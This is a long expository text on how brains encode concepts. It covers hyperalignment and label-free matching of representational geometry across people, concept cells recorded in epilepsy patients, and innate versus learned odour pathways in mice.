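A readout that fires when the first unit exceeds 2.5 detects faces in brain A and houses in brain B. Yet the distances between the patterns are the same in both brains: the face is √2 ≈ 1.4 from the dog, the dog is √8 ≈ 2.8 from the house, and the face is √18 ≈ 4.2 from the house. Both brains therefore represent a dog as more like a face than like a house.

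*Representational geometry* is the full set of these distances, regardless of which neurons carry the patterns. Researchers can compare two people by correlating their tables of distances, without knowing which neuron in one brain matches which in the other. But the tables do not show how a readout should weight the neurons. In brain B, a face detector would have to fire when the second unit falls more than 2.5 below its baseline, and researchers could not work out that rule from the distances alone.

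On graph paper, a quarter turn clockwise takes brain A's points to brain B's. In this simple case, B's first unit behaves like A's second, and B's second behaves like A's first with the sign reversed. Most rotations mix all the units, so no unit in one brain has a single counterpart in the other.

### How hyperalignment works

*Hyperalignment* is a method for finding and undoing such rotations (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020, *Hyperalignment*). Researchers first arrange each person's data as a matrix, for example with one row for each moment of a film and one column for each voxel. Because everyone watches the same film, a given row refers to the same moment in every matrix.

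They then multiply each matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the whole cloud of patterns without stretching it. All the distances within a person's data stay the same. For person i, with data matrix Bᵢ and rotation Rᵢ, the method looks for the rotations that minimise the total error:

Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖², where M = (1/N) Σᵢ BᵢRᵢ

M is the average of all N people's rotated data, and the squared double bars mean that we square every entry of the difference and add them up. In practice, the algorithm aligns one person to another, then each further person to the average so far, and repeats the process.

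In the two-unit example, M lies halfway between the two brains' patterns. The squared differences from M, summed over both brains, are 9 for the face, 5 for the dog and 9 for the house, so the total error is 23. Rotating each of B's patterns a quarter turn anticlockwise, from (x, y) to (−y, x), reduces the error to zero.

A low error proves little on its own, because a rotation of 1,000 voxels has almost half a million adjustable angles and can fit noise. Researchers therefore calculate the rotation from one part of the data and test it on another. In the example, the face alone would leave two possibilities, a rotation and a reflection, which would send B's dog to (2, 1) or (2, −1). The face and the house together leave only the rotation. The dog then serves as a test, and the rotation sends it to (2, 1), where brain A has it.

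A variant called connectivity hyperalignment can align people's data even when they watch different things or simply rest. It replaces the shared stimuli with target areas elsewhere in the brain, and each row of the matrix records how closely each voxel's activity rises and falls with that of a target area.

### How much alignment recovers

Haxby and colleagues report three tests on people who watched a film. The first tests whether a computer can use other people's responses to identify which short segment of the film a person was watching, where chance accuracy is below 0.1%. The second measures how well two people's tables of distances correlate within small patches of cortex, and the third measures how well their connectivity profiles correlate.

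| Test | Anatomical alignment | Response hyperalignment | Connectivity hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments identified | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Correlation of local geometry | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The first row shows that much of the information that seems to differ between people is shared but laid out differently in each person. Using connectivity alone recovers most of the gain, even without using the fact that everyone saw the same film.

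The geometry improved because the researchers aligned many small overlapping patches and combined the results, which allowed information to move from one patch to its neighbours. Rotating the data only within fixed regions would have left the correlation at 0.21, because a rotation does not change distances. Suppose a group of voxels that distinguishes hands from tools lies a few millimetres further forward in Ben than in Anna. With anatomical alignment, it may fall inside a patch in Anna and outside the same patch in Ben, and their local geometries will then differ. Hyperalignment moves Ben's group into the matching patch.

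Alignment also helps researchers find functional regions. Once someone has watched a film in the scanner, researchers can predict that person's map of face responses from other people's localizer scans. In several parts of visual cortex, the local correlation between the predicted and measured maps exceeds 0.80. A film is useful because it produces a wide variety of brain states, and rotations calculated from a narrow set of stimuli work less well for other stimuli.

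### The remaining gap

Even after alignment, the computer misidentified about 86% of the film segments, and a correlation of 0.32 is far from 1. Noise must account for much of this mismatch. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) compared people's responses to repeated viewings of the same photographs. Within a single person, the distances from one viewing correlated with those from another at only 0.18 before further processing and 0.53 after it. The stimuli and methods were different, so this is only a rough guide, but we can hardly expect two people's brains to match better than one person's brain matches itself.

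Some of the gap may also come from the method, since a rotation within small patches cannot capture every possible relation between two codes. But part of it reflects real differences between people. Haxby and colleagues found that the differences left after alignment were smaller than those before it, but more consistent across datasets.

These differences are also related to behaviour. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) used connectivity during mental tasks to predict the general intelligence scores of 876 people. Averaged over regions, hyperaligned fine patterns explained 27.3% of the variation in scores, compared with 17.6% for fine patterns matched by a conventional method and 14.9% for coarse ones. The study examined connections rather than the codes for particular concepts.

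Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, examined the codes more directly, using responses to films. They found individual differences at every level of detail they could measure, from the largest patterns of activity to very small ones. These differences predicted how people's later recall of the films differed. Two people watching the same film therefore seem to have slightly different information in their visual cortex, however well we align their responses. Twin studies suggest that genes explain little of the fine variation that remains after alignment.

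### Which dimensions people share

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) examined which parts of the code are common to different people. The study used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. It broke the responses down into dimensions, which are directions in the space of activity patterns, and ranked them by how much the responses varied along each. Variation fell steadily with rank, but the later dimensions still carried reliable information about the images.

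After hyperalignment, the researchers could detect shared dimensions across a more than hundredfold range of ranks, with the upper limit set by the number of photographs everyone had seen. With anatomical alignment alone, they could detect only about the first ten, which correspond to coarse gradients across the cortex. A readout that used the same weights at the same positions in everyone would be limited to roughly these dimensions. Reading the rest of the shared code would require different weights in each brain. The two people's codes also diverged gradually at higher ranks, so the finest distinctions may be more individual.

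The coarse distinctions that neuroscientists have studied most are a small part of this code. Haxby and colleagues found that during a film, the distinction between faces and objects accounted for 7% of the variation in responses on the underside of the temporal lobe, while the largest dimension accounted for 22%. These percentages depend heavily on the stimuli. A closely related distinction, between more and less animal-like things, explains over half the variation when people look at still pictures of animals and objects, but only 6% during a film. Experiments that show isolated objects may therefore explain some of the modular view's appeal.

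The similarity between people also varies across the cortex. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared the geometry of responses to scenes in the same eight people. Agreement between people was strongest in the early visual areas and extended into later visual areas along the underside and top of the brain. It was weaker in the prefrontal cortex, where it may partly reflect attention and task demands.

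There is less evidence about meaning. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, a converter trained only on silent films could also transfer a model of word meanings. This suggests that the relation between two people's visual codes also applies, at least partly, to their codes for meaning.

### Decoders that transfer between people

A practical test of shared codes is to train a decoder, a program that infers what someone is seeing from their brain activity, on one person and then use it on another. *MindAdapter* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is the lack of a way to calibrate the decoder to each new person, rather than a lack of data.

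The calibration can be fairly brief. *Duala* (2026) starts with a decoder trained on several people and adapts it to a new person with about one hour of scanning, 2.5% of the full dataset. *Few-Shot Cross-Subject Neural–Image Retrieval via Stimulus-Anchored Latent Bias Calibration* (2026) describes methods that convert the new person's activity into a common space, adjust the decoder itself, or add a small correction. So most of what a decoder learns from other people remains useful, but it still needs some data from the new person.

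The two people don't need to have seen the same pictures, either. In *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) first trained a decoder to predict visual features of pictures from the brain activity of one person, the target. The researchers had extracted these features with an artificial vision network. They then trained a converter to turn a second person's activity into patterns from which the target's decoder could recover the features of the pictures the second person had seen.

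The converter worked about as well when the two people saw pictures from entirely different categories as when they saw the same pictures. Images reconstructed through it were only slightly harder to identify than those from a decoder trained on the person's own brain. The converter also worked between people scanned at different laboratories. But the method requires a record of what each person saw, because the pictures' features link the two brains.

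### Matching brains without labels

In principle, the distances alone might be enough to match two brains. *Gromov–Wasserstein matching* takes two tables of distances, with no information about what the rows stand for, and looks for the pairing that makes the tables agree best. In its simplest form, it minimises

Σᵢⱼ (Dᴬ(i, j) − Dᴮ(π(i), π(j)))²

Here Dᴬ(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in brain A, and π(i) is the item in brain B that the method pairs with i. In the two-unit example there are six possible pairings, and only the correct one gives an error of zero. The dog is the item outside the most distant pair, and the face is the member of that pair closer to the dog. Once the method has paired the items, researchers can calculate the rotation as in hyperalignment. With hundreds of items, there are too many pairings to check them all, so the algorithm improves a single pairing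 step by step and may get stuck on a poor one.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected judgments of how similar 93 colours look. Among people with typical colour vision, they could match one group's colours to another's, red to red, using only each colour's relations to the others and no labels. These relations seemed to differ in colour-blind people.

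Brain activity is noisier. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* (Takeda, Abe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to responses to 515 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. It correctly matched 21% of the photographs using the primary visual cortex and 11% using later areas on the underside of the temporal lobe, compared with 0.2% by chance. Many errors were near misses, such as matching a dining table with a chair. However, these results came from averaging the distances over groups of four people, and matches between individuals were not reliable.

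The method matched 93.6% of 118 scenes in the primary visual cortex of mice, using recordings of individual neurons pooled over groups of 16 animals. It failed in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals, even though the tables of distances there had a correlation of about 0.4. A moderate correlation between two geometries therefore doesn't guarantee that they can be matched without labels.

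Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did succeed with individuals, using the same eight people and the same 515 test photographs. They first learned a compressed version of each person's responses that stayed stable when a photograph appeared again. Then they grouped the patterns into clusters, matched the clusters between two people by their relations to one another, and refined the match into a rotation. They used only photographs that the other person had not seen for this.

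After the rotation, the correct photograph ranked first out of 515 in 78% of cases, and in 82% after the researchers combined all eight people into a common space. With labelled pairs of photographs, the figure was 88%. Gromov–Wasserstein matching scored only 1.1% on less processed responses but 46.5% on the compressed ones, so noise was probably a large part of why it had failed between individuals.

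This is strong evidence that people's visual codes share a detailed geometry, but the test was favourable in several ways. Everyone's photographs came from the same large collection, so each viewer saw about the same mix of people, animals and kitchens. Two people with very different lives would not have such similar visual experience. The researchers also processed all eight brains with the same kind of encoder, which may have made the geometries more alike, and they tested only vision. The method needed thousands of responses from each brain, recorded long after the person had learned to recognise the things in the pictures.

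Symmetry can make label-free matching fail even with perfect data. Suppose we replace the dog in the two-unit example with something exactly halfway between the face and the house, at (1.5, 1.5) in brain A. Swapping the face and the house then leaves every distance unchanged, so the wrong pairing fits as well as the right one. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026) proves in general that when two sets match perfectly, the best pairing is unique if and only if no rearrangement of the first set preserves all its distances.

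*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) demonstrated the problem with nine hues evenly spaced around a circle. Shifting every hue by one place leaves the distances between them unchanged, however many evenly spaced hues there are. Searching 64 times longer barely improved the match, while nine irregularly placed points were easy to match. In tests on artificial vision networks, changing only the choice of colours reduced the rate of severe mismatches from 75% to 2%.

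People's actual judgments of the nine hues could be matched, because people do not perceive the steps around the colour circle as equal. Everyday objects are also irregular. In a set of 200, Xu and Kanan found no way to mislabel half or more of the objects without noticeably changing the distances. Symmetry is therefore mainly a problem for regular sets of stimuli, such as evenly spaced tones or angles, and less so for the concepts people learn in ordinary life.

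It is also unlikely to explain another failure in the study by Takeda and colleagues. Their matching was no better than chance in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that contains the hippocampus, even though they used the same photographs that had worked in the visual cortex. They suggest that activity there depends more on context and on what each person is thinking. But fMRI also detects little where only a few scattered neurons carry the information, so the failure may reflect the limits of the scanner as much as the nature of the code.

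## Single neurons that respond to one concept

Researchers recording from people with epilepsy have found scattered *concept cells* in the medial temporal lobe, the region where Takeda and colleagues could not match people's codes. A concept cell responds to one person, place or thing, whether the patient sees a photograph of it or reads or hears its name. A scanner would probably miss these cells. They would be a convenient target for a hardwired pointer, because a readout connected to the right ones would not need a complicated set of weights.

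### Recording from a patient's neurons

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but must first find it. If scans and scalp recordings don't clearly locate it, they implant thin probes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks. They place the probes according to medical need, often in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the nearby entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex.

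For research, each probe also carries a bundle of nine fine wires that stick out a few millimetres from its tip. Eight record and the ninth serves as a reference. A wire picks up spikes from several neurons at once, but each neuron's spikes have a slightly different shape, so software can usually separate them. When it can't, researchers treat the mixed signal as a "multi-unit", and most studies count both multi-units and single neurons as "units".

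Spike sorting matters because the most selective neurons fire very rarely. In one 16-minute recording, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire in the hippocampus. Only 1% came from a neuron that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and its response could not be seen until software separated its spikes from the rest.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers show the patient about 100 pictures on a laptop, six times each. The pictures include celebrities, landmarks, animals and often the patient's own relatives. The researchers quickly analyse the data, then return with new pictures of whatever produced a response.

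### From photographs to names

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used this method with eight patients. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to a particular photograph, they measured how well its spike count separated the pictures of that person from all the other pictures. A score of 1 means every picture of the person produced more spikes than any of the other pictures, and 0.5 is chance level. They calculated the same score for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures and counted the unit as invariant if its score for the person was higher than all 99.

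Fifty-one units passed. The best known was in one patient's hippocampus and scored 1 for the actress Jennifer Aniston. It fired about five spikes in response to each of seven different photographs of her and was almost silent for the other pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. The name looks nothing like the photographs, so a shared visual feature cannot explain the response. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a picture and a name, although the researchers did not test names in every session.

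Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and to a Bahá'í temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's response matched what the patient thought the building was.

A later study, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, added spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of its examples. One neuron responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms.

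Concept cells can also respond when the thing they represent is out of sight. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked patients to compare two pictures shown one after the other, for example by deciding which object was bigger. One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. It also responded to a strawberry if the patient had to compare it with the tie, but not if the task was to count coloured crosses. Of 61 concept cells, 33 behaved this way. Turner's imagined death circuit would need this kind of signal.

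### Cells with a preference before the story

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) collected the largest of these samples of concept cells in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. In the morning, they looked for pictures that made neurons respond in each of 17 patients, then wrote a short illustrated story around up to 12 of these pictures. In the evening, they tested the neurons again with the pictures and their written names, and then the patient learned the story. They kept recording through the night and ran another test the next morning.

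Of 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures in the evening or morning tests. Niediek and colleagues call these "selective units" and use "concept cell" only for the 86 that also responded to the written name.

| Region | Selective units | Also responded to the name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |

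The neurons already preferred particular pictures and names before the patients learned the story. While patients recalled it, concept cells in the amygdala and hippocampus fired more before the matching picture appeared, but those in the parahippocampal cortex showed no significant increase. Bausch and colleagues likewise found that concept cells made up the smallest share of selective neurons in the parahippocampal cortex.

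Niediek and colleagues chose pictures that had already produced responses, so the counts do not show how common concept cells are in the brain as a whole. A unit that responded to none of these pictures might have responded to something else, and a unit that responded to "exactly one" did so out of at most 12.

### Why they are not grandmother cells

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined a neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a similar proposal by Jerzy Konorski from about the same time. In the extreme version of this idea, the brain's neurons and concepts correspond one to one.

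The Aniston cell was almost certainly one of many neurons in the patient's brain that responded to Jennifer Aniston. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded an average of 47 units per session. If only one neuron had responded to her, the chance of finding it in a session would have been about one in 20 million.

Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a million neurons represent a given concept, and that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 different people or things. They regard both figures as upper limits, because the pictures shown to patients were often personally important to them and the most selective neurons are easy to miss. Even with a million such neurons, a fibre that reached a random neuron in the medial temporal lobe would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one for a particular concept, and that neuron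 might respond to many other things as well.

Responses to ordinary pictures are also evidence against each neuron responding to only one concept. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports that when 25 patients saw 100 pictures from ten categories, 785 of 4,917 units (16%) responded to at least one picture. If people know 10,000 things and each neuron responds to only one of them, 100 pictures should activate about 1% of neurons. Some of the excess probably comes from multi-units, which combine signals from several neurons.

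A neuron that responds to more than one thing often responds to related things. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. De Falco, Ison and colleagues tested this in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016), using 261 units that responded to more than one picture. To measure how closely two people or places were associated, they counted how often web pages mentioned them together. Pairs that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs, and visual similarity did not explain the difference.

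The tendency was modest. A neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated one, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one. The responses came too quickly to be explained by the patient seeing one person and then thinking of the other.

Some scholars nevertheless call these neurons grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, notes that Quian Quiroga rejects the label, but a commentary on that history argues that these neurons and grandmother cells are the same because both respond to a meaning across the senses. The disagreement is partly about whether a grandmother cell has to be the only one for its concept. A hardwired pointer would have to find the right neurons under either definition.

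### Which neurons represent which concept

Nobody has found a map of concepts in the medial temporal lobe comparable to the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. The wire that picked up the Taj Mahal neuron also picked up one that responded to Vladimir Putin. De Falco and colleagues examined 72 electrodes that each recorded at least two responsive units, and found that the pictures preferred by units on the same electrode were no more closely associated with each other than other pairs of pictures were. A neuron's position at this scale is therefore a poor predictor of which concept it represents.

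A coarser or less obvious order could still exist. Niediek and colleagues could locate their electrodes only to within about a millimetre, which is not precise enough to identify the subdivisions of the hippocampus. The recordings also reveal little about a neuron's molecular type, so they cannot rule out that some types are more likely to become concept cells.

The concepts these neurons respond to depend heavily on the patient's life. Rey and colleagues report that pictures of the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers running the experiments are most likely to produce a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. The patients had not known the researchers before the study. No gene could contain information about a particular researcher, so the brain must be able to assign neurons to new people within days.

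Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, observed neurons acquiring new associations. They first found neurons that responded to a person but not to a landmark, or the reverse, and then showed the patient a composite picture of that person at that landmark.

One neuron in a patient's hippocampus initially fired 13.1 spikes per second in response to a picture of a family member, but only 3.6 in response to the Eiffel Tower, about the same as at rest. The patient learned the pairing after seeing a composite picture of the two once, and the neuron's average response to the tower alone then rose to 7.6 spikes per second. Of 51 units that had responded to a picture before learning, 21 came to respond to the picture paired with it as well. Patients typically needed only two or three trials to learn a pair.

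Of the 562 neurons that did not respond to any picture at first, only three showed a specific increase for a new pair. The brain therefore seems to encode a new association mainly by broadening the responses of cells that already responded to a picture. This is compatible with Niediek and colleagues' finding that concept cells already had preferences before the story. The researchers chose the pairings, so the brain could not have evolved circuits specific to them.

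### Excitability and chance

Experiments in mice suggest how chance might influence which neurons represent something new. In 2007 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues studied the lateral amygdala, which helps a mouse remember that a tone predicts an electric shock. Most neurons there receive the necessary input, but only about a quarter become part of the memory.

The researchers used a virus to increase CREB, a protein that regulates other genes, in a random minority of these neurons. After the mice had learned to fear the tone, neurons with extra CREB were several times more likely than their neighbours to show a molecular sign of recent activity. The total number of active neurons stayed about the same, so the treated neurons had apparently taken the place of others. In a second study, the group killed the neurons with extra CREB after training, and the mice lost their fear of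 the tone. Killing a similar number of random neurons did not have this effect.

CREB makes neurons more excitable, so they fire in response to weaker input. In later experiments, increasing excitability directly, just before training, also made the treated neurons more likely to become part of the memory. This is probably because excitable neurons fire early, which strengthens their synapses and activates inhibitory cells that suppress their neighbours.

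A neuron's excitability changes over hours, partly because of its recent activity. Genes can specify how neurons compete to join a memory without determining which neurons will join it. Two brains with the same genes and the same experience could therefore use different neurons for the same concept.

Applying this explanation to human concept cells is an inference, because nobody has changed the excitability of neurons in a person's medial temporal lobe and then checked which of them came to represent a new concept. Rey and colleagues describe evidence that inhibitory neurons there respond to more pictures than excitatory ones do, which would fit a similar competition. Ison and colleagues' results also fit it, but they have a simpler explanation. A neuron that already responds to a person will be active when that person appears in a composite picture with a landmark, so its synapses with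 the inputs for the landmark could strengthen whether or not it was unusually excitable beforehand.

### Animals in the right amygdala

The assignment of concepts to neurons is not completely random, because some regions respond more to certain categories. The clearest example is in *A category-specific response to animals in the right human amygdala*, for which Mormann, Dubois and colleagues (2011) recorded from 489 single neurons in the amygdalae of 41 patients as they looked at pictures of people, animals, landmarks and objects. Neurons in the right amygdala were more likely to respond to animals than to the other categories, and their responses to animals were stronger. The left amygdala and the hippocampus showed no such preference.

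Whether an animal was cute or frightening made no detectable difference. Animals made up only a tenth of the pictures and people nearly three quarters, but rarity probably does not explain the effect, because landmarks and objects were also rare and did not produce it. Mormann and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects the importance of animals as predators and prey during evolution.

Monkeys provide a partial parallel. In *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, neurons in one macaque responded more strongly to snakes and faces than to other pictures. The second macaque contributed only seven responsive neurons, too few to show much about whether the pattern is general.

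These findings are evidence against the idea that every neuron in the medial temporal lobe is equally likely to represent anything. They could reflect an innate bias, perhaps in the connections that bring visual information to the amygdala, although adults have also had decades to learn about animals. The human amygdala's responses to animals began after about 324 milliseconds on average. They began earlier than its responses to other categories, but late enough for the signal to have come through the cortex's object-recognition areas rather than through a fast innate route beneath the cortex.

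The preference is only statistical, and it is for a broad category. Across both amygdalae, a given neuron had only about a 1% chance of responding to a given animal picture. A readout that pooled many neurons in the right amygdala might give a weak signal for animals, but it could not identify a particular animal, such as the family dog.

### How long a preference lasts

Concept cells can keep their preferences for at least several hours. Rey and colleagues found what was probably the same Taj Mahal neuron five hours after its first test, and it responded similarly. When they showed each picture 25 to 35 times, responses weakened over roughly the first 15 presentations, then levelled off above the resting rate, so the responses do not depend on a picture being new.

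Niediek and colleagues report that many of their concept cells kept the same preference for at least 24 hours. Others may not have, because a cell counted as a concept cell if it responded to both picture and name in the evening, the next morning or both. Some pictures that produced a response on the first morning no longer did by the evening, possibly because the electrodes had moved slightly. When a response disappears, researchers often cannot tell whether the neuron has changed or the electrode has stopped picking up its signal.

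For longer periods the evidence is indirect. Many patients had known the people in the pictures for years, and De Falco and colleagues take the responses to associated pairs as evidence that the medial temporal lobe stores lasting associations, but this doesn't show that the same neurons had encoded those associations throughout. They also contrast their 4% figure for closely associated pictures with the experiment by Ison and colleagues, in which 41% of responsive units acquired a new association. They infer that most of these new responses eventually disappear, although the two studies measured different things and neither followed the same neurons for weeks.

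Researchers can follow neurons for longer in rodents. De Falco and colleagues cite a study in which only about 15% of place cells kept their preferred locations for up to 30 days in a familiar environment. In the mouse's smell cortex, the neurons that respond to a given odour change over weeks. If human concept cells also change, even a fixed readout that had reached the right neurons would gradually stop working.

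## Smell: learned codes without a fixed layout, and a separate pathway for innate reactions

Researchers can rarely trace the connections of a patient's concept cells or switch the cells on and off, but they can do both with neurons in mice. Smell is a good sense to study this way because the same signals go to one area that mainly supports learned responses and to another that supports innate ones, so researchers can compare the wiring of the two.

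### From the nose to a fixed address

Each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose uses only one kind of odour receptor. An odour usually activates several kinds, and each kind responds to several odours, so the brain has to identify an odour from the combination of receptors it activates.

Neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to two glomeruli, small knots of fibres and synapses in the olfactory bulb. Each bulb has about 2,000 glomeruli. Miyamichi, Amat and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical representations of olfactory input by trans-synaptic tracing*, reconstructed the bulbs of three mice in which the glomeruli for one receptor glowed green. After they aligned the bulbs, the corresponding green glomeruli lay within a few glomeruli of one another.

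A glomerulus therefore has a fairly reliable neural address, so a genetic wiring rule can link whatever activates its receptor to a response without any learning. This is enough to produce an innate reaction to a chemical in fox secretions, but not to identify the concept of a fox.

Mitral and tufted cells carry the signals out of the bulb. Each cell receives direct input from a single glomerulus, and each glomerulus supplies 20 to 50 of these cells. Their fibres branch to several areas, including the piriform cortex and the cortical amygdala, a layered area on the surface of the amygdala.

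### Scattered input and patchy input

In *Distinct representations of olfactory information in different cortical centres*, Sosulski, Bloom and colleagues (2011) traced the fibres from single glomeruli. Under a microscope, they guided a fine glass tube into one glomerulus and used an electric current to drive dye into the cells connected to it, nine on average. Five days later, the dye had spread along the fibres.

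In the piriform cortex, the fibres from each glomerulus spread over the whole area with no visible preference for any part. The patterns from the same glomerulus in two mice were no more alike than the patterns from two different glomeruli. In the cortical amygdala, the fibres from each glomerulus formed broad patches in about the same place in different mice. A sorting program given 14 of these amygdala patterns, from three known glomeruli, matched 79% of them to the correct glomerulus, compared with about a third expected by chance. The patches overlapped a great deal, so an amygdala neuron could still combine signals from many glomeruli.

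Miyamichi and colleagues traced the connections in the opposite direction. They infected a few neurons in the cortex with a modified rabies virus that crosses only one synapse backwards, to identify the bulb cells that fed them. Single cortical neurons received input from several glomeruli. The glomeruli feeding the piriform cortex were spread throughout the bulb. In six of ten experiments on the cortical amygdala, the glomeruli providing input were disproportionately in the upper part of the bulb, which other experiments had linked to innate reactions. They found no finer map within the amygdala, so the evidence for a detailed layout there comes mainly from the dye experiment.

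Single cells also seem to lack this order. *Sensory maps in the olfactory cortex defined by long-range viral tracing* (2011) compared the branches of individual mitral and tufted cells in two of the bulb's target areas. One area preserved the bulb's large-scale layout and the other rearranged it, but individual cells did not follow a fixed pattern in either. Even when two cells in the same mouse were connected to the same glomerulus, 70% to 90% of their branches did not overlap. The consistent patches in the cortical amygdala may therefore depend on pooling the fibres from a glomerulus.

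The activity of piriform neurons fits their scattered input. In *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* (Roland, Deneux and colleagues, 2017), researchers used a fluorescent protein to record the activity of 1,706 piriform neurons at six sites while anaesthetised mice were given 13 odours. A simple decoder identified the odour on 94% of trials using all the neurons and on 71% using a single site, compared with about 8% by chance. Neurons that responded most strongly to the same odour were no closer together than they would be in a shuffled map. The same test detected clusters that the researchers had added to simulated data. However, the sites were at most about a millimetre apart, so the study could have missed a very gradual trend across the cortex.

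### Training arbitrary cells

If piriform neurons have no preassigned meaning, training should be able to give almost any group of them a meaning. Choi, Stettler and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Driving opposing behaviors with ensembles of piriform neurons*. They used a virus to make an arbitrary small set of piriform neurons sensitive to light, so that a flash could activate them without any odour. When they paired the flash with an electric shock, the mice learned to flee, and when they paired it with a reward, the mice learned to seek the reward. Mice could also learn a different response to each of two sets of cells.

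The areas that receive piriform signals can therefore learn to associate a pattern of activity with good or bad outcomes, even if they could not have evolved to recognise that pattern. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim that no piriform neuron has an innate effect on behaviour, because an arbitrary set would contain a mixture of neurons, and the effects of a few innately attractive or aversive ones could cancel out or be too weak to notice. The flash also makes the neurons fire together in a way that an odour would not.

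### Silencing the innate pathway

*The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior* (Root, Denny and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which mice explored a chamber with an odour in one of its four quadrants. A mouse with no preference would spend 25% of its time in that quadrant. The researchers had modified the bulb's output cells so that light silenced them. By shining light on the cortical amygdala, they could block the bulb's input to that area and leave its input to other areas largely intact.

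Without the light, the mice spent about 9% of their time in the quadrant that contained TMT, a chemical from fox secretions. With the light on, this rose to 23%, close to chance. Blocking the same input also removed their attraction to a component of rose oil. They had spent 37% of their time in its quadrant without the light. Both reactions returned when the light was turned off. Blocking the input to the piriform cortex did not reduce the avoidance of TMT, but Root and colleagues warn that the light may not have reached enough of this large area.

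They also tested whether activity in the cortical amygdala was enough to produce the reactions. They exposed mice to an odour and used a genetic tag to make the neurons that responded to it sensitive to light. Later, with no odour present, they used light to activate those neurons whenever a mouse entered one quadrant. The mice avoided the quadrant if the odour had been TMT and sought it out if the odour had been the rose component. Activating neurons that had responded to a neutral odour had no clear effect. Unlike in the piriform experiment, the mice needed no training with the light.

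Root and colleagues did not test whether silencing the cortical amygdala spares learned reactions to odours. Sosulski and colleagues cite older work in which damage to the amygdala abolished innate reactions to odours but left learned ones intact, though damage is a much cruder intervention than silencing with light. Root and colleagues think the cortical amygdala may well take part in learning, because it receives a major projection from the piriform cortex. Through this connection, an odour that a mouse has learned to fear could come to activate the same neurons as an innately frightening one.

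That arrangement would still not require innate wiring that picks out particular piriform neurons. Amygdala neurons could produce avoidance innately, and learning could strengthen whichever piriform inputs to them were active when something bad happened.

### How the cortical amygdala produces attraction and avoidance

In the simplest innate circuit, one group of amygdala neurons would respond to bad odours and another to good ones. Root and colleagues found some support for this. Only 4% of the neurons they had tagged with the rose component also responded to TMT, and near the front of the area, aversive odours activated neurons that attractive odours did not.

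Later recordings found a less orderly arrangement. Iurilli and Datta (2017), in *Population coding in an innately relevant olfactory area*, compared the cortical amygdala with the piriform cortex and found similar codes in both. Neurons in each were about equally selective and reliable, and their combined activity distinguished odours equally well. The recordings showed no sign that neurons in the cortical amygdala were arranged by odour or sorted odours into good and bad.

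Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, suspected that the two earlier studies disagreed for technical reasons. The genetic tag builds up over minutes and probably needs strong activity, while Iurilli and Datta used two-second odour puffs and recorded mostly from the middle of the cortical amygdala. Howe and colleagues therefore used repeated five-second puffs and imaged 345 neurons in the front or back of the area in 13 mice. The mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours.

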